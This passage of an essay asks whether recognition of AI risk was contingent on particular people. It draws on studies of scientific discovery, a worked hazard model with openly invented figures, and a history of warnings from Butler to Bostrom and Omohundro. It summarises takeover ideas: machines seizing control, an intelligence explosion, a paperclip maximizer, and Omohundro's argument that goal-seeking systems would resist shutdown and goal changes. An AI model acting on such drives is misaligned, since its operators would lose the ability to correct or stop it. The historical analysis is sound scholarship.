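Aylward also discusses an earlier argument of Kidd's for reversing the burden of proof. Kidd argued that to show a scientific result was inevitable, you would have to show that the questions, methods and institutions behind it were inevitable too. He thought it arrogant to suppose that anyone could do this, and concluded that we should all be contingentists and argue only about how strong a form of contingentism to accept.

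Aylward rejects both defaults, arguing that science is too varied for one answer to fit all of it. Genes might be contingent and electrons inevitable, so each claim needs its own investigation. He thinks this makes "put up or shut up" a much weaker challenge, because it becomes many separate demands about particular cases.

A general presumption that ideas appear once conditions are right, or that history is full of accidents, should not count as evidence about whether the recognition of AI risk was inevitable.

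### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Tetlock and Belkin wanted the generalizations behind a counterfactual to hold in cases researchers can observe. One generalization is that prominent individuals influence what a field works on. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested it in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small fields around 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. Because the deaths were premature, the fields had little time to prepare, so the comparison fields give a reasonable picture of what would have happened if the scientists had lived.

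After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about a fifth, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while that leader was alive.

The results are strong evidence that a field's agenda can depend on one person. They also show that others fill the gap that person leaves, and may take the field in another direction. This supports the idea that the people involved affect the form that recognition of AI risk takes.

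The study cannot show whether a field would have existed without its founder. The scientists had already built up their subjects before they died, and their papers and students remained. Their fields also had money and many researchers who could move in, whereas organized work on AI risk in its first years consisted of one tiny institute. The early advocates were outsiders to AI research rather than leaders of it, and most of the leaders disagreed with them. Those leaders may be the closer match to the scientists in the study. Perhaps their skepticism discouraged others from taking up the subject, and AI risk would have been recognized earlier if fewer of them had been skeptical.

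### The same music market in eight worlds

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came closer to running history again. In an experiment published in 2006, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

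The worlds' rankings then diverged. One song ranked 26th out of 48 among visitors who could not see the download counts, and this ranking served as a measure of its quality. The song finished first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. The differences between worlds grew when the website ranked the songs by popularity, which gave visitors a stronger signal about other people's choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

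This is direct evidence that small early differences can grow large when people pay attention to what others are paying attention to. Researchers partly choose topics this way, by looking at what their colleagues, journals and funders consider important. A topic of middling appeal might therefore flourish in one history and disappear in another. If AI risk was such a topic in 2005, a few early supporters could have mattered a great deal.

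But unlike the songs in the experiment, AI systems changed between 2005 and 2023. An event like the release of ChatGPT would have reached every world at once, and might have made AI risk resemble one of the best songs, which did well almost everywhere. The experiment also tested which songs would succeed, when some were bound to, so it cannot show whether a subject that attracted little attention for many years would eventually have attracted more. Downloading a song also takes little effort, whereas a scientist who changes fields gives up years of work and has to persuade critics.

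### A worked example with invented rates

A small model can combine rising capabilities, early advocates and pre-emption. All its figures are invented. It starts at the beginning of 2005 and treats recognition as a single event that either capabilities or advocates can cause. Capabilities alone cause it at a rate of 1% a year at first, 5% from 2015 and 50% from 2023. Advocates, if there are any, add 10% a year throughout.

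These are continuous rates, which work like continuously compounded interest. To find the chance of recognition by a given date, multiply each rate by the number of years it applies, add up the results, and call the total H. Then:

P(recognition by that date) = 1 − e^(−H)

Without advocates, H at the end of 2024 is 10 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.5, which gives a 78% chance of recognition by then. With advocates, H is 10 × 0.11 + 8 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.60 = 3.5, which gives a 97% chance. The median date is when the chance reaches 50%, at H = 0.693. It falls in 2011 with advocates and in 2023 without them.

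| Chance of recognition by the end of | With advocates | Without advocates | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67% | 10% | 57 |
| 2022 | 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 2024 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 2029 | over 99% | 98% | 2 |

Removing the advocates delays the median date of recognition by twelve years but makes almost no difference to whether recognition has happened by the end of 2029. So when something happens can be far more contingent than whether it happens. Two people who agreed on every number in the table could still disagree about whether the advocates "mattered" if one cared about recognition by 2015 and the other about recognition by 2030.

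In 77% of the model's histories with advocates, the advocates bring about recognition before the end of 2024 and before capabilities do. Removing them lowers the chance of recognition by that date by only 19 percentage points, because in most of those histories they pre-empt capabilities, which would have brought about recognition by then anyway. Using the 77% to measure the advocates' effect would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the outcome depended on them.

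The year of recognition is evidence about its cause. The chance that the advocates were responsible equals their share of the total rate at the time. That share is 91% (0.10 out of 0.11) if recognition comes in 2011 and 17% (0.10 out of 0.60) if it comes in 2023. In reality, governments took up AI risk in 2023. Only 10% of the model's histories with advocates have no recognition by the start of that year, so the 10% rate invented for the advocates is probably too high for government policy. It may be more reasonable for a lower level of recognition, such as discussion at a professional meeting.

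In the model so far, capabilities have the same effect with or without the advocates, but this could be wrong in several ways. If the advocates drew money and talent into AI, capabilities would have risen later without them. If they made developers more cautious, capabilities might have risen sooner. And if they prepared researchers to see a powerful new system as a warning about loss of control, the same system would have caused less alarm without them. The next table gives an invented example of each. With advocates, the median date is still 2011 and the chance by the end of 2024 is still 97%.

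| If there had been no advocates | Median date | Chance by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities have the same effect | 2023 | 78% |
| Both increases in the capability rate come five years later | 2028 | 33% |
| Both increases come five years earlier | 2018 | 98% |
| The final capability rate is 15% instead of 50% | 2024 | 55% |

If capabilities come five years later, recognition by the end of 2024 goes from fairly likely to unlikely. If they come five years earlier, the median date without advocates is still later than with them, but recognition by the end of 2024 is slightly more likely. In the last row, the median date barely moves, while the chance of recognition by the end of 2024 falls by more than twenty percentage points. The conclusion therefore depends more on how the advocates affected the other cause than on their own rate of 10%.

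## Was the danger described independently more than once?

The recognition of AI risk depended little on its early advocates if other people would have made the same argument without them. One way to judge this is to count the people who reached the argument independently. Such multiple discovery happened with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed without learning it from the other. If either had died young, the other would still have found it.

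In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable and listed 148 cases of independent discovery or invention. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, proposed in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had already claimed that every discovery is in principle made independently by more than one person, even if it appears to have only one author. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. This is unusually clear evidence of independent discovery, because those scientists could not have learned the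 results from him.

Merton still thought individuals mattered. He thought a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would eventually reach the same results together. On this view, losing one exceptional scientist would mostly delay discoveries.

### Why a list of names is weak evidence

Merton himself saw a gap in the argument. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many investigators it takes to make success likely. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of investigators, a discovery could stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

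Studies of how often multiple discovery happens have found low rates. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, found that 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery.

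Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 67% at the lower rate (0.98^20) and 54% at the higher one (0.97^20). Most ordinary ideas would therefore stay unpublished for at least two decades. Clancy thinks that important ideas are rediscovered more often, and he notes that the yearly chance may rise or fall as a field develops. But his figures are a good reason not to assume that somebody else would soon discover every dropped idea.

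It is also hard to say when two people have had the same idea. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. People usually decide afterwards, when they already know which version succeeded and can search older writing for passages that resemble it. The economist Don Patinkin used a stricter test, which a passing remark would not have met, when he examined supposed forerunners of John Maynard Keynes. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, which criticizes his approach, says he looked at the "central message" of each earlier work and rejected several well-known candidates.

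People who seem to have worked separately often turn out to have shared sources, as with the rediscovery of Mendel's laws. In 1959, the historian Thomas Kuhn made the conservation of energy a famous example of simultaneous discovery, with twelve pioneers. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, extends the list to twenty and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work.

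As Brooke points out in an essay on simultaneous discovery, Darwin and Wallace shared more than the industrial competition around them. Both remembered the economist Thomas Malthus at a critical moment. Industrial competition did not depend on any one author, but Malthus might never have written his book. Whether the recognition of AI risk was contingent also depends on whether the people who described the danger had read the same few texts or had only seen the same machines.

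### Butler, Turing and Wiener

The usual list of warnings starts with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent in June 1863, under the name "Cellarius", to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler had been studying Darwin, and his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) also includes a dialogue on the *Origin of Species* that came from the same reading.

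In the letter, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he predicts will one day be to them what intellect has been to humans. By then, people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expects the machines to be kind masters, since they will depend on humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this has become impossible, people are already enslaved.

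Butler was partly joking, as when he imagines courtship between steam engines. Two years later he sent the same newspaper a letter that instead treated machines as extensions of the human body. But the first letter passes Patinkin's test, because its main point is that people will lose control to machines through their own efforts to improve them. It doesn't describe any conflict over goals, since Butler's machines have no "evil passions" and are morally better than people. Bostrom later argued against this kind of optimism with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.

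Butler is the earliest author on the list, so he counts as independent. But he did not invent the question. He mentions often hearing people debate which creature would succeed humans as ruler of the Earth, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* had already described a creation turning on its maker.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing predicted that machines would take control. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had expanded the ideas in his letters.

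Turing, the second author on the list, cites Butler, the first. He took the picture of machines in charge from Butler, but his reasons for expecting it were different and applied to the computers he was working on. He would probably have reached the same conclusion without reading *Erewhon*, though nobody can show this.

Wiener worried about the purposes people give to machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he wrote that if a machine works too fast for people to interfere once they have started it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared the danger to old stories about magic that grants wishes literally, and discussed a program that had learned to beat its programmer at checkers.

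Wiener and Turing had met in England in 1947, and few people worked on computing at the time. But Wiener's central claim, that a machine could do great harm by carrying out its instructions exactly, appears in neither Butler's letter nor Turing's talk. Butler and Turing thought machines would take control because they would become more capable than people. The most likely source of Wiener's idea is his own field, cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

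Bostrom makes the same point with his paperclip factory as Wiener did in his article. Burden and colleagues recount another version, in which the designers try to fix the goal by asking for exactly one million paperclips, followed by a safe shutdown. The system makes them but can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

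### Good and the authors who followed him

Good and Turing had broken German codes together at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In Turing's account, machines would get ahead of people by living longer and exchanging ideas. In 1965, Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would get ahead by building better machines. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would be better at that one too.

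Good's warning is a single clause, a proviso about control at the end of a sentence. Under a strict reading of Patinkin's test, he discovered the intelligence explosion but only mentioned the danger.

That distinction matters because people can believe in an intelligence explosion without fearing it. Vinge, who drew heavily on Good, wrote in 1993 of a coming "singularity", a word that the mathematician John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected a singularity, which he dated to 2045. Vinge feared extinction, but Kurzweil was much more confident that people could control human-level AI. Both men therefore held the "same idea" if it means rapid self-improvement, but only Vinge held it if it means AI risk.

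The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook, has a short section near the end headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell and Norvig took the form of the question from a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right. The section is more a prompt for reflection than an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it hardly counts as a discovery of the danger. It does show that by then two AI researchers thought students should consider the consequences of success. Anyone writing such a textbook knew Turing's work, so Russell and Norvig had earlier ideas to build on.

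The connections become closer around 2000. Yudkowsky's institute took its name from the singularity, and he and Bostrom had both belonged to a 1990s email list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Yudkowsky's "default scenario" made the political consequence of Good's intelligence explosion explicit. As Burden and colleagues describe the scenario, an AI improves itself so quickly that it could gain almost absolute physical power over the world.

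Yudkowsky went further than Good or Vinge in trying to specify what goals such a system should have. In his first design, the system's main goal was to become more friendly, and it would refine its understanding of friendliness through experience. He later proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Both proposals try to solve the problem Wiener had raised, for the kind of machine Good had described.

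Bostrom's contribution was to separate the parts of the argument. He defined superintelligence without saying how anyone would build it, and the orthogonality thesis does not assume any particular goals. His argument therefore does not depend on a particular design, whereas Yudkowsky's early work did.

The last author on the list, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking system would develop "drives" that do not depend on its particular goal. It would try to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve a goal if it no longer exists. For similar reasons it would try to improve itself, acquire resources, behave rationally and resist changes to its goal. Wiener's machine is dangerous because somebody gave it the wrong purpose, but Omohundro's argument implies that a system with an ordinary purpose could also have reasons to resist its operators. Bostrom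 later developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Omohundro had discussed his ideas with Yudkowsky and thanked him in the paper, but the general argument was Omohundro's own.

### How many independent discoveries were there?

In the table, an author is "independent" if no earlier author on the list is known to have given him a main part of the argument. An author is "partly dependent" if he knew of an earlier warning, or worked closely with someone who had given one, but added an important step. An author is "dependent" if the main step came from someone else.

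| Author and date | Main claim | Had read or knew | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines will come to rule because people keep improving them | Darwin | Independent |
| Turing, 1951 | Thinking machines will overtake people and take control | Butler's *Erewhon* | Partly dependent |
| Wiener, 1960 | A machine may pursue the wrong purpose too fast to stop | Had met Turing | Independent |
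| Good, 1965 | Machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion | Had worked with Turing | Partly dependent |
| Vinge, 1993 | The explosion could cause human extinction | Good | Dependent |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | AI researchers should ask what happens if they succeed | Turing's work | Partly dependent, and hardly a warning |
| Yudkowsky, from 2000 | A self-improving AI needs a design that keeps it benevolent | The singularity literature | Partly dependent |
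| Bostrom, from about 2000 | A superintelligence could have any goal, including a disastrous one | The singularity literature and Yudkowsky | Partly dependent |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources | Yudkowsky | Partly dependent |

Ten authors therefore account for only two clearly independent discoveries of the danger, and the first came before electronic computers existed. It seems fair to count Turing as a third, since little of his reasoning came from Butler. Good might be a fourth, but he and Turing had known each other for years, and it is hard to say which of them had which idea first.

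Butler, Turing and Wiener had somewhat different ideas. The modern argument combines four claims: that machines could surpass people, that this could happen quickly, that their goals could be wrong and that they would resist correction. No author before 2000 centered a single argument on all four. Several authors independently thought that machines might escape human control, but that is a much vaguer idea. The complete argument was developed only once, by a line of authors who built on each other's work.

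The small number of independent discoveries could also understate how likely people were to recognize the danger on their own. As Clancy notes, once an idea is in print, the people most capable of rediscovering it tend to read about it first. Vinge had read Good, so we can't tell from his essay whether he would have thought of an intelligence explosion by himself, though it would not be surprising if he had.

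A better test would be a community that built computers but had no access to these texts. The Cold War offers a similar case in mathematics. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and then found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Able people on one side had not found what the other side knew. All ten authors in the table published in English, and most worked in Britain or the United States. We can't tell from the list whether the danger occurred to few people elsewhere, or whether the English-speaking advocates who later looked for forerunners searched in their own language.

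Even so, it is fairly good evidence that the idea did not depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Its main parts were in print before either began writing, and Omohundro's later addition follows from thinking about what goals require. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, somebody else would very probably have put the parts together, though perhaps ten or twenty years later and less persuasively.

### Why having the idea was not enough

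The AAAI panel met at Asilomar fifty-eight years after Turing's talk and mostly set the subject aside. Wiener, Good and Vinge had all published warnings in the meantime. None of them was obscure, and Wiener was one of the best-known scientists in America. If stating the danger had been enough to make people recognize it, they would have done so decades earlier.

Merton distinguished between making a discovery and getting other scientists to absorb it. Scientists often publish findings that nobody notices until someone else uncovers or rediscovers them. He used this to argue that repeated discoveries are not wasteful, because each one improves the chance that somebody will listen. The two stages need separate probabilities. If the chance that somebody would describe AI risk was 99%, and the chance that a profession would then take it seriously was 30% (invented figures), the chance of both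 was slightly under 30%. Multiple discovery is evidence about the first probability but has almost no bearing on the second.

X-rays show how wide the gap between the stages can be. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) reports that a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and a friend made X-ray pictures six years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in 1895, but filed the pictures away. It also reports that William Crookes, who invented the type of tube that produced the rays, noticed that photographic plates fogged near it and complained to the manufacturer that the plates were defective. Röntgen was the one who investigated. Some people conclude that the discovery was inevitable, since so many scientists were using these tubes. Others reply that several of those scientists had seen the effect without investigating it.

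Good's position in 1965 was a little like that of the two Pennsylvanians. He had described something that might threaten everyone, but no research program followed. Unlike Röntgen, who could show people a photograph of the bones in a hand, Good had only an argument about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

Burden and colleagues think much of the early skepticism arose because early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims. For that reason, they consider it reasonable that Martin Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, the Christian doctrine that believers will be taken up to heaven. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro began to supply the framework in the 2000s by treating AI systems as rational agents that choose whatever best serves their goals. The observations came later, when engineers encountered the predicted failures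 in working systems.

Merton offered a less flattering explanation for why scientists ignore some ideas, using multiple discovery itself as his example. Many people had noticed it over a century and a half, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, yet he found the subject still "condemned to repetition without extension". He blamed this on resistance among scientists, who disliked being reminded that somebody else could have done their work. AI researchers may have had a similar motive for avoiding the thought that their own success could be dangerous. But they also had good reasons to think that success was far away, and it is hard to tell from the outside which of these led them to ignore the danger.

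The warnings did not always alarm even those readers who took powerful AI seriously. Yudkowsky, for example, already knew the literature on the singularity when he set out to make the singularity happen sooner.

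## How much depended on particular people and accidents?

Printed warnings alone had changed little, so the case for contingency is strongest for 2000 to 2015, when a few people founded institutes, wrote a bestseller, brought AI researchers together and found donors. If those steps depended on individuals or on luck, and nobody else was ready to take them, a slightly different past could have left recognition of AI risk about where it was when Good wrote in 1965.

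A dataset compiled in 2026 gives some idea of how few people were involved at first. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Excluding grants and other payments, five of these events date from 2005 to 2012, 27 from 2013 to 2016, and 82 from January 2024 to June 2026. The first five are the foundings of the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI (which the dataset dates to 2005, though it was founded in 2000), DeepMind, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. All except DeepMind, a company for building AI, were mainly about risk or the community around it.

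The compiler warns that the counts reflect how much was collected rather than how much happened, and that recent years were searched in far more detail. The warning is justified, because the five events listed for this period omit Omohundro's 2008 paper, the 2009 Asilomar meeting and the Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 AI conference. The true number must be several times higher. Still, the dataset has almost no grants before 2014, and the field in those years consisted of a handful of small organizations whose members mostly knew one another.

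### A founder who changed his mind

Accounts differ on what Yudkowsky wanted when he founded his institute, and so on how easily he might never have turned to the dangers of AI. MIRI describes a reversal, in which case he could easily have carried on as he began. Burden and colleagues say the institute set out to build *safe* advanced AI and that he already saw some of the risks, which would put him halfway to his later view. They also report that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which fits MIRI's version a little better.

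His project might have led anyone running it to worry, whatever their temperament. Anyone designing an AI that improves itself has to decide what it should aim for, and a mistake may be impossible to correct once the system is more capable than its designer. But Kurzweil expected much the same future and stayed optimistic, so expecting it didn't automatically lead to worry.

Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom might have filled his role as a thinker. Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, before there was an institute to prompt him. In a passage Khatchadourian quotes, he predicted that people would probably build superior artificial intellects even if nobody could guarantee that they were harmless.

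Yudkowsky would have been harder to replace as a recruiter. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say that his writing was formative in their decision to join the field. That writing included work on AI and also *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction. Vinge, a novelist with readers of his own, or Omohundro, who had a clear technical argument by 2008, could have made the case for worrying about AI, but it is much harder to imagine either of them drawing young people into the subject with fan fiction.

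However, these testimonies come only from people who joined the field. A student who would have found the subject a few years later through a textbook or a professor will still credit whatever reached her first. This is another case of pre-emption, so we can't tell from a long list of researchers who credit Yudkowsky how many of them would have stayed out of the field without him. My best guess is a large share before 2010 and a much smaller share afterwards, but no survey has measured this.

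### A chapter that became a book

When the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, Bostrom was struggling with a large book on existential risks, his term for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Khatchadourian reports that he had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. Over time he found many of these less compelling, while the AI chapter kept growing. Eventually he pasted it into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*.

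With one small change, Bostrom would have published a survey of many dangers that included a chapter on AI, instead of expanding that chapter into *Superintelligence*. Martin Rees had already written a general book of this kind, *Our Final Century*, and it did not make AI risk a public issue. A second survey, even a good one, would probably have given Bill Gates and Elon Musk less reason to talk about AI in particular.

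The new file was only partly an accident. The chapter grew because Bostrom found the argument about AI stronger than the others, and he would probably have acted on that judgment eventually. If he had finished the survey first, he might have written the AI book next, in 2017 or 2018. Chance mattered more in earlier events. In 1996, as a graduate student in London, he found the email list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian group that hoped technology would overcome disease and death. His Oxford institute later opened with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. Without the list, Bostrom might still have found these ideas elsewhere. Without Martin, he would have needed another rich donor interested in the distant future, and there were few in 2005.

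Bostrom's own account of the subject suggests that few people could have replaced him. He told Khatchadourian that cranks, science fiction and the popular media had traditionally dominated it, and that serious academics kept away for fear of looking like crackpots. Someone had to risk their career and write carefully enough that philosophers and scientists would read the result. Khatchadourian saw the book's contribution as rigor rather than deep originality, since most of the ideas were already circulating on the fringes. This suggests that it would have been harder to find another author like Bostrom than another source for the ideas.

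Stuart Russell is the most plausible substitute for Bostrom. Nineteen years before *Superintelligence*, he and Norvig had asked in their textbook what would happen if AI research succeeded, and he later founded a research center at Berkeley on making AI compatible with human interests. A book by Russell might have persuaded AI researchers more easily, because he was one of them. It might also have come later, because Russell, unlike Bostrom, had not spent most of his career writing about superintelligence.

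Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was lucky in its timing. Khatchadourian suggests that the book drew a strong response partly because AI had just made striking advances. If Bostrom had published in 2009, the same argument would have reached readers before those advances, when phones could barely recognize speech. Burden and colleagues say only that the book's publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

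### The president who knew Good

In 2007 the members of AAAI elected Eric Horvitz, a scientist at Microsoft, as their president. Until then, Khatchadourian writes, the association had given virtually no attention to the ethical and social implications of its members' work. Horvitz had a personal reason to be curious, because he had been friendly with Good, whom he remembered as a funny man who called many of his own ideas "partly baked." Now people outside the field were studying Good's essay on the intelligence explosion like scripture. Horvitz thought it would be useful to find out whether researchers could prepare for a bad outcome, even an improbable one.

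He chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research, but the participants mostly rejected the comparison. They objected that nobody understood intelligence well enough to say whether a machine's intelligence would keep rising or soon reach a limit. They also suggested that better software might not be enough, because a machine might also have to learn slowly from experience, and that a program that rewrote itself might break. Some panelists worried that the meeting was a response to "a perception of urgency" that had come largely from outsiders, and that holding it might alarm the public for no reason.

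If another candidate had won the election, the panel would probably not have met in 2009, because no earlier president had called one and few others had known Good. Several people could have organized something similar later. Bart Selman, the other chair, was interested, and David McAllester thought the idea worth taking seriously. Oren Etzioni had once written a short paper on such questions, but concluded they were too remote to think about productively.

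It is less clear what would have been lost without the panel. It may have prepared the way for 2015 by making loss of control a subject respectable researchers could discuss without embarrassment. Both chairs later helped organize the conference in Puerto Rico, which supports this. But the panel also gave skeptics a professional verdict to cite, which may have discouraged younger researchers for a few years. Nobody can be confident that recognition would have come later, rather than sooner, without the panel.

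Horvitz's decision was also a response to outsiders, including the advocates around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had taken up Good's essay. His friendship with Good was an accident that mattered only because these outsiders had already made Good's idea worth discussing. Without them, Horvitz might have convened a panel on something else.

### Bringing advocates and donors together

Private introductions are harder to trace than books and meetings. Few people write them down at the time, and people embellish stories about who introduced whom once those involved become famous. The 2015 Puerto Rico conference is better documented.

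Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, hosted the conference. He told Khatchadourian that the guests were "not people who are usually in the same room," and that somebody had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time of Bostrom's session, he said, they were ready to listen to each other. Tegmark had an interest in calling his own conference a success, but his account fits what happened next. Researchers applied for Musk's money instead of mocking it. Bostrom's institute helped judge the proposals and also received $1.5 million from Musk for a policy unit.

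If Tegmark had held a conference on cosmology instead, Musk would probably still have spent money on the problem somehow, because he was already worried about AI. But he might not have found a program that was backed by leading figures in the field and let ordinary university researchers apply for the money.

Open Philanthropy also funded the field, and its spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the last figure was a single grant to OpenAI. On these numbers, losing Musk would have delayed the field by perhaps a year or two. But the compiler of the 323-event dataset credits the Puerto Rico conference with bringing in Open Philanthropy as well. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's funding depended on the same event as Musk's. The compiler admits that such causal claims are interpretation,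 and Open Philanthropy could also have heard about the subject through effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

Knowing people still matters in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to check the background of "a random person from the internet." Repeated across many hiring and funding decisions, this preference gives early friendships a lasting influence.

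### How the community found its successors

A group can become less dependent on a few founders by learning to recruit. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this group did so in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community," meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, classifies their work as an ethnography, a study based on observing how a community behaves.

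Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy focused on four activities, according to their abstract: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthened each other.

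Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who wants to know whether her work will do harm. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* there and discovers forums where people debate the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to make AI risk her career. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums, all without needing to meet Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

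Forecasts reach outsiders by turning a vague worry into a date or probability they can argue about. Prizes pay people to work on questions the community has chosen, and some entrants stay. Members of the community then move into companies, universities and policy organizations, where they can influence discussions of AI long after any single institute has closed.

This suggests that individuals mattered most at the beginning. Losing one person in 2003 might have meant losing the institute, its readers and everyone those readers later recruited, while the forums and career advisers would have survived such a loss in 2020. The study cannot show how large the difference was, because it describes one community and does not compare it with a field that lacked one. Much of its material also comes from after 2015, so it explains the movement's growth better than its survival through the first decade.

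Recruiting people through a few channels risks creating a monoculture, according to *Epistemic Norms*. People who learned the argument from the same forums will tend to use the same jargon, trust the same colleagues and miss the same objections. A few people's tastes can also decide what everyone works on. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. Whether or not he is right about the research, he assumes that the field would have different priorities if a few people had different opinions.

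### The explanation from wealth and ideology

Critics of the community give a less flattering account of its growth. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) introduced *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, the special issue of the online journal First Monday that included the paper by Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. Their argument is about AI research in general, but applied to AI risk, it suggests that the subject became prominent because rich technologists found it appealing and paid people to work on it, while harms that interested them less, such as discrimination by existing systems, received less attention.

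In 2015 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the debate over AI risk was really about religion, and that it offered an end-of-days story to people who could not otherwise cope with the human condition. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard alignment with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

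The critics, too, imply that recognition was contingent, since the same technology would have led to a different public debate if the money had belonged to people with other interests. But unlike the claim about Yudkowsky or Horvitz, theirs does not depend on any particular donor. Thiel, Martin, Musk and the founders of Open Philanthropy made their money in different businesses and disagreed about a great deal. If one of them had lost interest, the others would still have been rich and drawn to ambitious ideas about technology. Changing the outcome would mean changing the outlook of a whole class of people, which is far from a minimal rewrite of history. On the critics' own account, then, recognition may have been quite insensitive to small accidents.

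Part of their story is well supported. Transformer reports that donors with close ties to effective altruism dominate the funding of AI safety, and that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, which, if anything, makes the outlet's criticism of the arrangement more credible. A field that depends on so few donors will naturally study what those donors care about.

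Donors amplified the worry about AI risk, but the timing makes it less likely that they created it. The advocates had very little money in the first decade, and they developed most of their ideas on such small sums. The large grants came after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the first successes of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Some donors also became worried by reading the advocates' books, as Musk's recommendation of Bostrom suggests.

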